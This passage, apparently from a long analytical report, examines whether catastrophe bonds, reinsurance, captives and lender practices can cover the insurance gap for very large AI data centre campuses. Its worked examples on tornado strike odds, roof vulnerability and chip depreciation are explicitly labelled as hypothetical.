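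In this arrangement, cat bonds and sidecars would add upper-layer cover against earthquakes, windstorms and floods. Swiss Re Institute lists the bonds as a remedy for accumulation, where one event could damage many insured sites. A reinsurer with shares in 30 campuses on the Texas coast might use one to cover a hurricane that struck several of them. For a very large loss at a single site, the Institute recommends other tools, such as shared layers and quota shares. Seo wants bonds to solve this single-site problem, so the two disagree about what the bonds are for as well as how many the market needs.

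Swiss Re Institute also thinks data centre lenders should accept cover based on the maximum probable loss, as lenders to petrochemical plants and offshore oil platforms have long done. If they did, a $30 billion campus would no longer need $30 billion of cover, and Seo's argument would be much weaker.

S&P reaches a similar conclusion about who will carry the risk. It expects groups of insurers and reinsurers to take an increasingly central role, with alternative capital starting to contribute as the market develops. But S&P is less hopeful that they will close the gap. It thinks owners will keep some large risks themselves, especially lost income and damage to computer equipment, often through a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to cover its own risks. It says insurance-linked securities will "potentially" help too. In an earlier report, S&P came closer to Seo's view, warning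 that a lack of insurance could limit how developers finance their projects, according to *Hyperscale data centres a growing but increasingly selective opportunity for re/insurers* (Wells, 2026).

Michael Stahel of LGT ILS Partners, a fund manager that could profit from the bonds, also thinks investors are well placed to complement insurers and reinsurers (Willard, 2026, *ILS capital providers well positioned to complement re/insurers' data centre needs*).

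Swiss Re would clearly benefit if reinsurers took the largest share. The Institute estimates that data centres will generate $91 billion of insurance premiums by 2030, and Lot called them an even bigger opportunity for reinsurers than for insurers. But Swiss Re also shares risks with investors through sidecars, so it could profit from their money too. S&P rates insurers and reinsurers, and says their handling of concentrated values will be a key consideration in those ratings, so it has more reason than a broker to worry about companies taking on too much risk.

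### Pawar's case for waiting

Pawar, head of insurance debt at Twelve Securis, doubts that a single data centre bond would justify the work of analysing it. At an industry conference in Miami, Pawar said that managers have models, systems and procedures for US hurricanes and earthquakes but would have to develop new ones for data centres, perhaps for "just one line item in your portfolio". Twelve Securis first wants to see an established market with a regular flow of deals, according to Artemis' *Investors show huge interest in data centre risk*.

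Some invented figures show why the number of deals matters. Suppose a fund can invest $20 million in the only data centre bond for sale and earn one percentage point a year more than on a hurricane bond with the same expected loss. That is an extra $200,000 a year. If a model licence and a specialist to use it cost $500,000 a year, the fund is better off with the hurricane bond. With ten such data centre bonds, the extra income would be $2 million a year, and the analysis might cost only a little more.

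Pawar also wants to know how the sites cluster, how well their operators perform and how high the attachment points should be. Other worries are business interruption and the chance that a failure at a large data centre would hit stock and bond prices at the same time as the cat bond. Even so, Pawar reported "a huge amount of interest" from the investors whose money Twelve Securis manages. They like the idea of adding a new risk alongside hurricanes and earthquakes, though many confuse data centre risk with cyber risk.

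Insurance Insider ILS reported that an unnamed manager discussed data centre cover with insurers at the January 2026 renewals, when many yearly reinsurance contracts begin, and decided against it. The proposal was for collateralised reinsurance, not a cat bond. The manager was unsure how to model the risk and value the buildings' contents, which are different reasons from Pawar's.

If every manager waited for a regular supply of bonds, no sponsor could sell the first one. This is more likely to happen in a market with so few large buyers. A sponsor may therefore have to pay the first buyers extra for their analysis, or offer a bond they can assess with the models they already have. A bond covering hurricane losses across a reinsurer's data centres would require less new analysis than one covering every cause of loss at a single campus.

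Niklaus Hilti of Euler, by contrast, is already planning a sidecar. He expects it to return more than 15% and called data centres "an historic opportunity" for the market, according to Insurance Journal. An insurance executive quoted in Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches* thought institutional investors had an opening "right now" because reinsurers wanted far more data than was available. Hilti has a reason to be enthusiastic, since Euler needs to raise money for its fund. Twelve Securis may be more cautious because it would have to explain any unexpected loss to its clients. As a buyer, it could also gain from sounding reluctant if sponsors responded with better terms.

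### Willis's argument that many owners seek too much cover

In July 2026 the broker Willis warned that many data centre companies may be buying more cover than their risks warrant because they have not fully understood or measured those risks. Jimenez-Sanchez (2026), in *Willis urges data centre sector to rethink insurance buying*, reported Willis's estimate that insurers worldwide could supply up to $15 billion of capacity for a large data centre risk if needed. Alastair Swift, who runs Willis's global specialties business, said in Risk & Insurance's *Data Centers Are Overbuying Insurance* that "the capacity is there".

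Willis wants owners to model realistic losses at each site before deciding how much cover to buy. Owners can also reduce those losses with flood barriers, stronger walls and roofs, and better earthquake design, all of which cost less to include at the start than to add later. Willis argues that such measures often protect an owner better than a higher insurance limit.

At the example campus, strengthening the halls could remove the need for a bond. If it reduced the maximum probable loss from $1.5 billion to $1 billion, the owner would still bear the first $100 million, and the $900 million of cover that insurers had offered would meet the rest. There would be no top layer left for the $500 million bond to cover.

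A lender might still ask for cover closer to the full $4 billion, and Swift acknowledged that lenders and investors expect strong protection. Willis hopes that better evidence about the risk will persuade them to accept a more tailored programme. Swiss Re Institute also wants lenders to accept limits based on realistic losses.

Willis also has a product to sell, an eight-part method for analysing data centre risks. But brokers often earn commission on the premiums their clients pay, so Willis could lose income by advising clients to buy less insurance. It may hope to make up the loss by winning clients from its larger rivals, Marsh and Aon.

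### Five questions that divide the four views

The table shows the answers that each view depends on for the main disputed questions. Some of these answers are implied by the argument for a view but not stated by its supporters.

| Question | Lenders will require bonds (Seo) | Reinsurers will lead (Swiss Re, S&P) | Investors should wait (Pawar) | Owners should buy less (Willis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
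| Is there too little ordinary insurance? | Yes, and the gap will last | Yes at the largest sites, but reinsurers can narrow it | Either answer fits | No, if owners insure realistic losses |
| Can the losses be estimated? | Yes, well enough to sell a bond | Increasingly, through engineering | Not yet at a worthwhile cost | Yes, site by site |
| Which structure fits? | Cat bonds | Shared layers, with bonds or sidecars near the top | A standard type of deal that recurs | A smaller programme and stronger buildings |
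| Does the price work? | Yes, because borrowers need the loan | Yes, in the upper layers | Only if returns repay the analysis | Prevention is often better value than more cover |
| Is the risk independent of financial markets? | Yes, or investors will want more pay | Largely, for natural disasters | Doubtful | Either answer fits |

The answer to the first question depends on what counts as enough cover. The $15 billion Willis thinks insurers could supply is half the insurable value of a $30 billion campus, but it could be well above the largest loss one event is likely to cause there. Seo's argument is strongest if lenders insist on cover for the full value and will not accept a guarantee from a company such as Google instead. Swiss Re's position would be harder to defend if several years of engineering work did not raise the limits insurers offer.

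Pawar's objection would be weaker if a reinsurer sponsored a similar bond every year, since managers could spread the cost of one model over many purchases. Willis's advice depends on engineers judging the worst plausible loss correctly, since an owner who buys less cover bears more of any loss above the engineers' estimate.

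## Is there too little ordinary insurance?

Willis says the market could provide $15 billion of cover for one data centre, the highest figure from any broker. That would probably be enough if owners insured only the maximum probable loss, but not for the largest campuses if lenders required cover for the full cost of construction.

### How much property stands at one site

In April 2026, S&P Global Ratings put the insurable value of the largest sites at $20 billion to $30 billion. By comparison, a very large bridge or tunnel can need a limit of $5 billion to $10 billion. In June, S&P gave a range of $20 billion to $50 billion for the construction phase alone, as Wells reported.

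Estimates of a campus's value differ partly because only some include the chips. Building one campus can cost more than $20 billion, according to Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026), and the total can double once the owner installs processors and other technology. A March briefing from the law firm Clyde & Co, *Data Centres at the Core* (2026), describes projects worth about $30 billion without their graphics processors and up to $60 billion with them.

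The property at one address may also belong to several companies. A developer can own the halls, a tenant the chips and a third company the power plant, and each buys its own insurance. Caroline St. Clair of Aon told the construction trade magazine ENR that their combined property at one campus could easily be worth more than $50 billion (*Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*).

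Few sites are this large. Guy Carpenter's count in March implies that roughly one project in 30 exceeded $7.5 billion, and the average project in Zurich's portfolio is worth $3 billion, which is within the usual limits of the construction insurance market. Any shortage is therefore concentrated at the largest sites, but these are becoming more common. Sedat Kunt, who leads Marsh's builders' risk practice, told ENR that large data centre projects had grown from $1–2.5 billion to $5–25 billion in two years.

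Even at the largest sites, developers do not always ask for full cover. Clyde & Co reports that they are seeking limits of $10 billion on projects worth about $30 billion. Those limits were still more than twice what the construction market usually provided at the time.

### Why lenders ask for the full cost

Comprehensive insurance has become a condition of finance for many large AI projects, according to Allianz Commercial's *The data center construction boom*. It makes sense for a lender to ask for cover of the full construction cost, even if the maximum probable loss is much lower. The site is often the lender's only security, as Seo argued, and the lender gets no more than its interest and principal even if the campus prospers.

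The lender may not have to pay for the extra safety of a higher limit either. Under an absolute triple-net lease, the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance. Rating agencies favour these leases because the rent is predictable, and a developer can borrow more against them, according to *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance.

Custom also affects how much cover is sought. Omer Farooq, a banker who took part in IFR's *PFI Data Centre Roundtables 2025* (2025), said that people in real estate were used to cover for full replacement value, while those in project finance had experience with maximum probable loss. The choice makes little difference for an ordinary office block, because one fire could destroy the whole building, but on a campus of a dozen separate halls the largest likely loss is far below the full value.

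Lenders also have some reason to distrust the lower figure. According to Wells, S&P distinguishes two estimates that insurers use. The maximum probable loss assumes that safety measures partly fail, while the maximum foreseeable loss assumes that they all fail. For example, the first might assume that weak sprinklers let a fire destroy one hall, and the second that the sprinklers and fire walls both fail and the fire spreads to the next hall. Swiss Re warns that a tornado can cross a campus and damage several buildings, so an estimate based on a fire in one building may be too low.

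A Swiss Re estimate cited by ENR suggests that most lenders need less than full cover. It found that natural catastrophe losses at a single data centre site could come close to $10 billion, which is half or less of the value of the campuses in question.

### How much cover insurers can supply

Published figures for capacity range from $250 million to $15 billion because they measure different things. Some describe the most one insurer will risk. Others describe a broker's programme, in which a panel of insurers has agreed in advance to cover projects that meet its terms, and a few describe the whole market.

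Several of the figures went out of date within months. Aon's Data Center Lifecycle Insurance Program offered $2.5 billion of cover in February 2026 and $3.5 billion in April, and Aon (2026) raised the amount to $5 billion on 20 July. The programme covers damage and delays during construction, then property damage and business interruption once the site is open. Willis published its estimate for the whole market a week after Aon's July increase, according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). The table also draws on Snape's *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* (2026).

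| Amount | Date in 2026 | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $250 million | June | One company: Munich Re's net share of a construction project | Snape |
| Low single-digit billions | April | One insurer: the limit some large companies offer on one site | S&P Global Ratings |
| Up to $5 billion | February | One insurer: FM's limit for certain clients, backed by reinsurance | Insurance Insider |
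| Up to $5 billion | By early March | One insurer: the reinsurance treaty arranged by Aon | Artemis |
| Up to $5 billion | July | One programme: Aon's panel of insurers | Aon |
| $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion | Mid-2026 | One project: the usual limit Marsh arranges for a very large site | ENR |
| Up to $8.5 billion | February | One placement: a tower of cover arranged by Aon | Insurance Insider |
| $4 billion to $4.5 billion | March | Whole construction market: its usual ceiling for one project | Clyde & Co |
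| Up to $15 billion | July | Whole global market, in Willis's estimate | InsuranceERM |

Adding these amounts together would count the same money several times. An insurer may belong to both Aon's panel and Marsh's, but it has one cap on what it will risk at any one address. FM's limit and Aon's treaty also depend on reinsurers that may support other insurers at the same site.

The construction ceiling applies only until a hall opens. After that, the owner insures the hall in the property market, where FM sells its cover and Marsh is seeking up to $10 billion through its Stratus exchange. Most construction policies cover only the building, Kunt told ENR, and the chips come under a separate operating policy. A campus built in phases can have both kinds of policy at once.

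Capacity also depends on what the policy covers. Developers often want cover for the rent they would lose if a fire or storm delayed the opening. Kunt said that lost rent could be almost as large as construction costs, so including it can nearly double insurers' potential loss. Marsh could arrange $8 billion or $9 billion of cover for damage alone, but less if the policy also covered delay.

Completed deals are better evidence than advertised maximums. The $8.5 billion tower is the largest that Insurance Insider reports, and Kunt knew of only three placements above $5 billion. Larger limits require many insurers. If each took the same share as Munich Re, a $10 billion tower would need 40 insurers.

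Willis's estimate that the market could provide $15 billion of cover "if needed" is plausible but untested. Willis's construction facility had roughly $3 billion in June, according to Snape, so most of the cover would have to come from insurers outside it. The estimate also doesn't include a price. Swiss Re says that insurers and reinsurers can provide only a fraction of what lenders ask for "at competitive rates" under traditional construction policies. Both could be right if the last few billion dollars of cover are available but expensive.

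### The same campus by two measures

Suppose that a campus is worth $25 billion and its engineers put the maximum probable loss at $6 billion, or 24% of the value. The $6 billion is an assumption, but brokers use similar percentages. Kunt would start with a limit of $2.5 billion, or 25%, on a $10 billion project. David Hayhow of the broker Lockton told Insurance Insider that a $10 billion data centre with several separate buildings could have a true exposure as low as $3 billion, or 30%.

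If insurers were willing to provide the full $15 billion, cover would still fall $10 billion short for a lender that wanted the campus insured for its whole value. A lender that accepted cover up to the maximum probable loss would require only $6 billion, leaving $9 billion of capacity unused. The deductible would slightly reduce the cover needed in both cases.

The result also depends on which capacity figure is right, as the table shows.

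| Cover available | Compared with the full $25 billion | Compared with a $6 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion, the top of Marsh's usual range | $21.5 billion short | $2.5 billion short |
| $4.5 billion, the usual construction ceiling | $20.5 billion short | $1.5 billion short |
| $8.5 billion, the largest tower reported | $16.5 billion short | $2.5 billion to spare |
| $15 billion, Willis's estimate | $10 billion short | $9 billion to spare |

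At the limits insurers usually provided in early 2026, the campus would be short of cover even for a realistic loss, but it would have enough if its broker could match the largest tower. Marsh's usual range is weaker evidence of a shortage than the construction ceiling, because Marsh sets limits by modelling the likely loss and some clients may not have wanted more.

A cat bond would help most in the middle of this range. A demand for full cover would leave a $10 billion gap, and a $1 billion bond would fill only a tenth of it. At the construction ceiling, the same bond would fill two thirds of the $1.5 billion gap if the loss came from a disaster it covered.

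The lender's exposure is smaller than the value of the campus because the owner's money absorbs losses first. Suppose the lender has lent $20 billion against a $25 billion campus and the owner has $6 billion of insurance. A $10 billion loss would leave $15 billion of undamaged property and a $6 billion insurance payment, $1 billion more than the loan. With a $12 billion loss, the lender would be $1 billion short. If the whole campus were destroyed, the shortfall would be $14 billion.

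These sums value the surviving halls at what they cost to build. If the disaster also destroyed the campus's only substation, the halls could be worth much less to a lender that seized them. Lenders that ask for full cover are partly protecting themselves against this risk, which estimates of physical damage leave out.

### How reinsurance concentrates the risk

In September 2026, Gianfranco Lot said that insurers pass on 80% to 85% of the cover for large infrastructure projects to reinsurers. This helps explain why more insurers do not always mean much more capacity. The figure excludes the part of a campus's value that nobody has insured.

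On the $25 billion campus, 15 insurers might each provide $1 billion. If each passed 80% on to reinsurers, it would keep $200 million, and the reinsurers would carry $12 billion in total ($12.75 billion at 85%). There are far fewer large reinsurers than insurers, so the same reinsurers would back many of the 15 policies. A reinsurer with a tenth of the $12 billion would have $1.2 billion at stake at one site, six times as much as any of the insurers.

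That is a lot for one company to keep, roughly five times Munich Re's net share of a construction project, which is about $250 million. A reinsurer that reached its cap would have to refuse the next insurer or pass some of the risk to others. A sixteenth insurer might then join the programme with only the $200 million it could afford to lose on its own, instead of $1 billion.

According to Artemis, Lot said this concentration "already exists in reinsurers' portfolios". Willis had said there was enough capacity less than two months before Lot said there was not. The two statements are compatible, because Lot was describing what lenders want and Willis what it thinks owners need. Lot's percentage is rounded, and his company sells reinsurance, but FM's limit and the treaty Aon arranged are examples of the practice behind it.

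Reinsurers may not know how much they have at stake at a site. Swiss Re notes that owners sometimes insure the building, the equipment and the power plant under separate programmes. A reinsurer could support all three without realising that they are at the same site. It could also cover several campuses near one another, a situation that Kunt called "probably one of the … time bombs waiting to happen". Insurers and reinsurers say they can provide enough capacity for clusters of data centres, according to Insurance Day's *Insurers grapple with data centre aggregation challenge* (2026), but they struggle to map what they have already covered, which makes their confidence less convincing. A reinsurer that discovered it had too much at one site would probably cut back, and capacity there could fall quickly.

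### What owners keep and how captives work

Patricia Kwan of S&P told ENR that insurance probably covers "only a third, maybe at best half" of the value of a very large campus. That would leave between $12.5 billion and $16.7 billion uninsured at the $25 billion campus. In November, the trade article *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) still reported that up to half of a campus's value might be uninsured.

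Kwan's estimate is rough. A limit of $3.5 billion, the top of Marsh's usual range, would cover only 14% of the $25 billion campus. Separate policies on the chips could explain part of the difference. Marsh's usual range of limits would cover 30% to 70% of a $5 billion project.

Uninsured value is also a poor measure of a shortage, because owners choose to leave some of it uninsured. The brokerage Webull cites reports that a $14 billion campus in El Paso, Texas, owned by a BlackRock fund and Meta, has at most $427 million of cover during construction and $450 million afterwards. If those second-hand figures are right, the owners arranged about a tenth of the cover that the construction market usually provides for one project, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the main reason the campus has so little.

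S&P expects data centre owners to keep much of the risk of lost income, partly because insurance for it is limited. Business interruption policies often exclude outages without physical damage, such as power cuts, and start paying only after a waiting period, according to an S&P analysis that Carrier Management republished in July. Owners also want insurance for the penalties they owe tenants when service falls below an agreed level, but demand for this cover exceeds supply.

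Large companies often insure the risks they keep through a captive, or in-house insurer. The parent supplies capital and premiums, and the captive pays claims from its own funds. The captive can also buy reinsurance, which gives the parent access to reinsurers that do not sell directly to industrial companies.

Without reinsurance, a captive does not move the risk out of the group. Suppose the campus owner's captive has $300 million of capital and issues a $2 billion policy. If a tornado caused a full claim, the captive could pay only the first $300 million, and the parent would have to supply the other $1.7 billion. A lender that accepts such a policy is relying more on the parent's finances than on the captive's.

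For the largest technology companies, that may be good enough. Swiss Re puts the combined capital spending of the five biggest cloud companies at more than $600 billion in 2026, so an uninsured loss of $10 billion would equal less than 2% of one year's spending. Their data centres are also spread across many regions. Snape compares these companies with ExxonMobil and Chevron, which have long insured deepwater projects themselves when the market could not. A developer with one campus and a large loan has no such reserves, and its lenders need outside insurance much more than the largest companies do.

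### What lenders do without full cover

A lender that cannot get full cover can accept a lower limit and look for protection elsewhere. S&P lists guarantees, cash reserves and strong commitments from the project's owners as substitutes. At Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, additional guarantees cover insurance shortfalls, according to Carrier Management.

Clifford Chance, which advised on the Hyperion financing, describes how such support affects the bonds that pay for data centres. Unlike cat bonds, these are ordinary bonds repaid from rent. If a highly rated company leases a whole campus and guarantees the rent or the building's later value, the bond's rating follows the company's. If the company gives no support, or its support is capped or starts only when rent begins, the rating depends on the project, and bondholders bear the construction risk.

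Meta's guarantee of the El Paso campus's value does not necessarily cover the same losses as insurance. The venture is borrowing $12.5 billion for the campus, and the leases run for four years at first, with options to extend them to 20 years. If certain conditions are met in the first 16 years, Meta will pay the difference between the property's value and a threshold of about $13 billion, which falls over time. Those conditions determine whether a tornado would qualify. Webull's claim that lenders would directly bear any uninsured loss may therefore be too strong, but lenders cannot assume that the guarantee works like a $13 billion property policy.

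Lenders can also lend less. If the owner of the $25 billion campus borrowed $13 billion instead of $20 billion, a $12 billion loss would still leave $13 billion of property, enough to match the loan before any insurance payment. The owner would have to put in another $7 billion of its own money, which usually costs more than debt. Additional insurance could be cheaper, and the extra cost of using the owner's money instead of debt is roughly the most a developer would pay for a cat bond.

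Amy Iannone of the contractor DPR Construction told ENR that construction policies on large campuses increasingly allow cover to "roll off" finished sections while work continues on others. An operating policy then covers the finished halls, and the construction policy needs a limit only for those still being built. This lowers the limit required from any one policy, though a tornado could still hit both parts of the site.

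Some lenders simply carry more risk. Kwan told Snape that the uninsured part falls back on the project's owner or developer and affects its debt rating. *Hyperscale data centres push beyond traditional insurance limits* (Captive International, 2026) reports that S&P thinks lenders may not fully appreciate how much of the risk of extreme losses is moving into data-centre financing. Extra cover would be most valuable to lenders to a single-campus developer during construction, before any large company has guaranteed the rent.

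## Can the losses be estimated?

Investors judge a cat bond's price against its expected loss, which comes from a model. Some of the model's inputs for data centres are reliable. US tornado records go back to 1950, and modelling firms have studied hurricanes and earthquakes for decades. But only a few of the largest AI campuses are fully running, so modellers have little experience on which to base estimates of how much damage a storm would do to one, what its chips would be worth at the time or how long it would stay shut.

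### From a storm to an expected loss

A catastrophe model starts with a long list of simulated storms or earthquakes, each with a location, a strength and a yearly probability. Vulnerability curves then convert the wind speed or shaking at a building into the share of its value that the event would destroy. Multiplying that share by the building's value gives the damage in dollars. Finally, the model applies the terms of the policy or bond, such as the attachment point.

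Suppose one simulated tornado has a 0.1% yearly chance of striking the $4 billion example campus and would destroy 30% of its insurable value, or $1.2 billion. The $500 million bond attaches at $1 billion, so it would pay $200 million. Multiplied by the 0.1% chance, that payout adds $200,000 to the bond's average yearly loss. The modeller repeats the calculation for every event on the list, adds up the results and divides the total by the $500 million principal.

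A bond that attaches at a high level of loss is very sensitive to errors in the damage estimate, more so than to errors in the tornado's probability. If the tornado were twice as likely, its contribution would double. If it destroyed 37.5% of the campus instead of 30%, its contribution would be two and a half times as large, because the $1.5 billion loss would use up the whole layer.

### What a count of tornado days measures

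Swiss Re produced the most detailed public analysis of the hazard. It combined CatNet, its natural hazard assessment tool, with US Department of Energy data on data centre capacity in each county, including sites planned or under construction. About 40% of US capacity could be in the significant tornado zones mentioned earlier, which have three or more days a year of tornadoes rated at least EF1. The Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale rates tornadoes from 0 to 5 by the damage they do, with EF1 starting at estimated winds of 86 mph. More than a quarter of capacity could be in places with three or more large-hail days a year, averaged over 64 years of records. Swiss Re found a similar concentration when it modelled hail under the current climate.

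These are shares of electrical capacity in gigawatts, not of insured value, and the department warns that it is highly uncertain how many planned projects developers will complete. Other published figures are even less precise. *More than half of planned US data centres at high risk* (Musselwhite, 2026) reports a finding by the Lloyd's insurer MS Amlin that 51% of planned US projects are in states at high risk of severe convective storms, but a large state can have both very stormy and fairly calm areas. Fortune (2026) reported that the climate analytics firm First Street put 79% of the world's capacity at high risk, but that figure includes heat waves, which can disrupt a site without damaging it.

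None of these numbers is the chance of a storm hitting a particular campus. Insurity's product sheet *Hail*, for example, lists CatNet's hail data as a risk class, an intensity and a number of days per year for each location. A day counts as a tornado day if there is at least one tornado anywhere in the surrounding area, but most tornadoes damage only a narrow strip.

At the average rate for the central United States between 1950 and 2003, an area of about 9,500 square miles would have three tornadoes a year of the strength that Swiss Re counted. A 1,100-acre campus covers less than two square miles.

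### The chance of a direct hit

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tornado Climatology of the Contiguous United States* has the figures for a rough estimate. The commission needed them to set design standards for reactors, which, like data centres, are expensive buildings on fixed sites. The report's central region covers most of the country east of the western Great Plains, apart from the eastern seaboard. The records for this region contain 36,911 tornado segments, each all or part of one tornado's path. The segments averaged about 4.7 miles long and roughly 820 feet wide.

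A tornado touches a site if the centre of its path passes within half the tornado's width plus half the site's width. Each mile of path therefore threatens a strip as wide as the tornado and the site together, which gives a simple formula:

yearly chance of a strike = (tornado width + site width) × miles of tornado path per year ÷ area of the region

The AI campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle uses for OpenAI's computing has eight buildings on 1,100 acres, according to Oracle (2025). If the site were square, each side would be 1.31 miles long. Adding the tornado width of 820 feet, or 0.16 miles, gives a target 1.47 miles wide. The commission's figures imply about 3,250 miles of tornado path a year in a region of 1.41 million square miles. The chance of a tornado hitting the site in a given year is therefore 1.47 × 3,250 ÷ 1,410,000, which is about 0.34%, or one strike in 300 years.

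Most of those strikes would be weak. Based on the commission's estimates of how often tornado winds pass a given speed, the annual chance of winds of at least 111 mph (EF2) somewhere on the site is about 0.1%, and the chance of winds of at least 136 mph (EF3) is about 0.03%. A single building with a footprint of 500,000 square feet would have roughly a 0.07% chance of being in the path of any tornado.

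The estimate is probably too high for damage to the halls. The campus has at most about four million square feet of floor space, which would cover only 8% of the land even if it were all on one level, so a narrow tornado could cross the site without hitting a hall. But the estimate might be too low for Abilene, because the rate is an average for a region that stretches from Texas to the Great Lakes. The records also end in 2003, and a modelling firm would use newer and more local data. Even if the true rate were double the average, though, the chance of a strike would be about 0.7% a year.

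Jimmy Keime, Swiss Re's head of engineering and nuclear, told Reuters that a full loss was very unlikely, according to Asia Insurance Post. John Seo's warning that one tornado could destroy a $30 billion site therefore describes a very rare event.

If a reinsurer covered 30 campuses of this size, all far apart, the chance of a tornado touching at least one would be almost 10% a year, and the chance of EF2 winds on at least one would be about 3%. Tornado losses at a single campus are too rare to test a model well, but a large portfolio could produce some evidence of whether the model is right within a decade or two.

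The assumption that the campuses are far apart matters more for wider storms, such as hurricanes, than for tornadoes. In places such as Abilene and Virginia, developers have built several sites within about 20 miles of each other. A typical tornado path is too short to reach many of them. A hurricane is much wider, and Swiss Re gives the example of a tropical cyclone that crosses a dense data centre market in Texas, bringing wind and flooding to many campuses and the infrastructure they share.

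Much of the new construction is inland, however, and a bond on the terms discussed in April would probably have covered only disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. A bond like that for the Abilene campus might have a low expected loss mainly because it excluded the tornadoes and hail most likely to damage the site. Fund managers seem to have recognised this. Insurance Insider ILS reported that the natural perils in their early talks with sponsors were severe convective storms, floods, earthquakes and wildfires.

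### How much damage a storm would do

A data centre's vulnerability depends heavily on its roof. A typical hall has a very large, low-sloped roof with many openings for pipes and cables, and the equipment underneath is highly sensitive to humidity. Hail or flying debris that would only damage the roof of a warehouse could let enough rain into a data centre to ruin servers. Many campuses also keep critical equipment outdoors, where hail can hit it directly. Allianz Commercial reports at least one loss of €50 million to €100 million at a very large data centre from damage to external cooling systems, but does not specify what caused the damage.

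The next table shows how much the roof could matter to the example bond. It assumes that the $4 billion campus has a site as large as Abilene's, and so the same chance of being hit by a tornado. The losses are invented, and the two cases differ in whether the roofs keep the rain out in weaker tornadoes.

| Strongest tornado wind on the site | Yearly chance | Loss if roofs hold | Loss if rain gets in |
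|---|---|---|---|
| Below 111 mph | 0.24% | $200 million | $1.2 billion |
| 111 to 135 mph | 0.07% | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 136 mph or more | 0.03% | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Expected loss on the $500 million bond | | 0.06% a year | 0.20% a year |

The tornadoes are the same in both columns, but the expected loss is more than three times as high if rain gets in. Even if every tornado that touched the site wiped out the bond, the expected loss would be only 0.34% a year, about a seventh of the cat bond market's average of 2.35% in February. An investor could be badly wrong about the roofs and still be unlikely to lose money from tornadoes. The sponsor would have more reason to worry, because it could pay several times what the protection was worth.

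Small details of the layout can change the damage from other perils too. People involved in the talks told Insurance Insider ILS that raising the chips by a few inches could materially reduce flood exposure, and that individual protective cases could limit wildfire losses. A vulnerability curve for an average data centre would not account for either measure.

Fire inside a hall needs a different kind of estimate, in which engineers assess the sprinklers, walls and equipment and have more past claims to check their estimates against. In a 15-year study by the insurer FM, which Swiss Re cites, fire caused 10.9% of data centre losses but 42.3% of their total cost. The average fire therefore cost about six times as much as the average loss of any other kind. Liquids, including leaks from sprinklers and cooling systems, caused almost 24% of the total cost.

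Newer figures from Allianz Commercial, which analysed 221 insurance claims worth about €677 million, show a similar pattern. Fire made up 59% of the cost and natural catastrophes 12%, according to Digital Insurance's *80% of new data centers face heightened catastrophe risk*. Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Boom Fuels Rising Fire, Water And Business Interruption Losses* (2026) reported that water damage was the most frequent cause, with 21% of claims, followed by wilful acts such as crime and cyberattacks with 19% and fire with 14%. These shares imply an average of about €13 million per fire claim and €1.5 million per claim of any other kind.

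Fire cost data centres five times as much as natural disasters in these claims, but that ratio may not hold in general. More than half the claims were in Europe, which has far fewer tornadoes than the United States. The sample may also be missing rare disasters, and one $3 billion tornado loss would reverse the ranking. All 221 claims together come to about $780 million, less than the $1 billion loss at which the example bond starts to pay. Claims of this size can help an insurer price the lower layers of a programme but are little help with the top one.

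Past fires may also be a poor guide because the equipment is changing. Many new data centres put lithium-ion batteries inside the server racks, adding a source of ignition that older equipment rooms did not have. In September 2025 a backup battery failed during maintenance at a government data centre in South Korea, and the explosion and fire disrupted 647 government services. A lithium-ion fire at a Singapore data centre a year earlier burned for more than 36 hours. FM's 2026 guidance for new data centres recommends walls that resist fire for two hours, up from one, and stronger sprinkler protection.

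Cooling is changing too. An ordinary server rack used 5 to 15 kilowatts, but an AI rack can use more than 100. Air can no longer carry away all the heat, so operators pipe liquid directly to the chips, which risks leaks beside the most expensive equipment on the site. The old loss shares could understate this risk. However, Swiss Re notes that FM has also added a long section on liquid cooling to its guidance, and builders who follow it may avoid some of the losses.

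### What the chips would be worth

Derek Blum, a senior director at the modelling firm Moody's, told Insurance Insider ILS that contents now make up 50% to 75% of a data centre's total value, compared with 30% to 50% a few years ago. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI infrastructure, estimates that the Abilene campus cost $31.2 billion. By Blum's percentages, its contents would be worth $15.6 billion to $23.4 billion. The average building and its contents would be worth $3.9 billion, so the loss of one building could be nearly four times the size of a $1 billion bond.

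Chips also lose value quickly, and a hall may contain new ones alongside much older and cheaper ones. Insurance Insider ILS gives Nvidia chips in data centres a typical shelf life of one to three years because of heavy use, but it cites no failure rates or resale prices, so the figure is best treated as one possible assumption. A chip can lose most of its resale value while it still works, and a company can write it off in its accounts over a different period.

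The effect on a claim depends on how the policy values equipment. Replacement cost cover pays for new equipment of a similar kind, while actual cash value cover makes a deduction for age. Suppose a tornado at the example campus destroys chips that cost $800 million new and does $400 million of other damage. The table compares the claim under replacement cost cover with the claims under actual cash value cover that depreciates the chips evenly over six years or three.

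| How the policy values the chips | Claim after one year | Bond pays | Claim after two years | Bond pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, with prices unchanged | $1.2 billion | $200 million | $1.2 billion | $200 million |
| Cash value, six-year life | $1.07 billion | $67 million | $933 million | Nothing |
| Cash value, three-year life | $933 million | Nothing | $667 million | Nothing |

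The same tornado could cost investors $200 million or nothing. With a three-year life, the claim falls by $267 million every year, so this tornado would no longer cause investors a loss by some point in the bond's first year. The wording of the policy therefore matters as much as the true life of a chip. Replacement cost cover removes most of the uncertainty about depreciation but adds uncertainty about prices, since an equivalent chip could become more expensive in a shortage or cheaper as newer chips do the same work for less.

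Values can also go up during the bond's term. If the owner replaced the $800 million of chips with $1.6 billion of newer ones, the same tornado would cause a $2 billion loss, and investors would lose the full $500 million. Sponsors could report the new values regularly and move the attachment point to keep the risk the same. Otherwise, the investors' risk would depend on what the owner buys as well as on the weather.

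This was one reason the fund manager mentioned earlier turned down data centre cover in January. The problem is narrower than the lack of disaster experience, because the owner has invoices for its chips and knows how old they are. A sponsor that passes on this information and states a valuation method in the contract solves much of the problem.

### How much income a shutdown would cost

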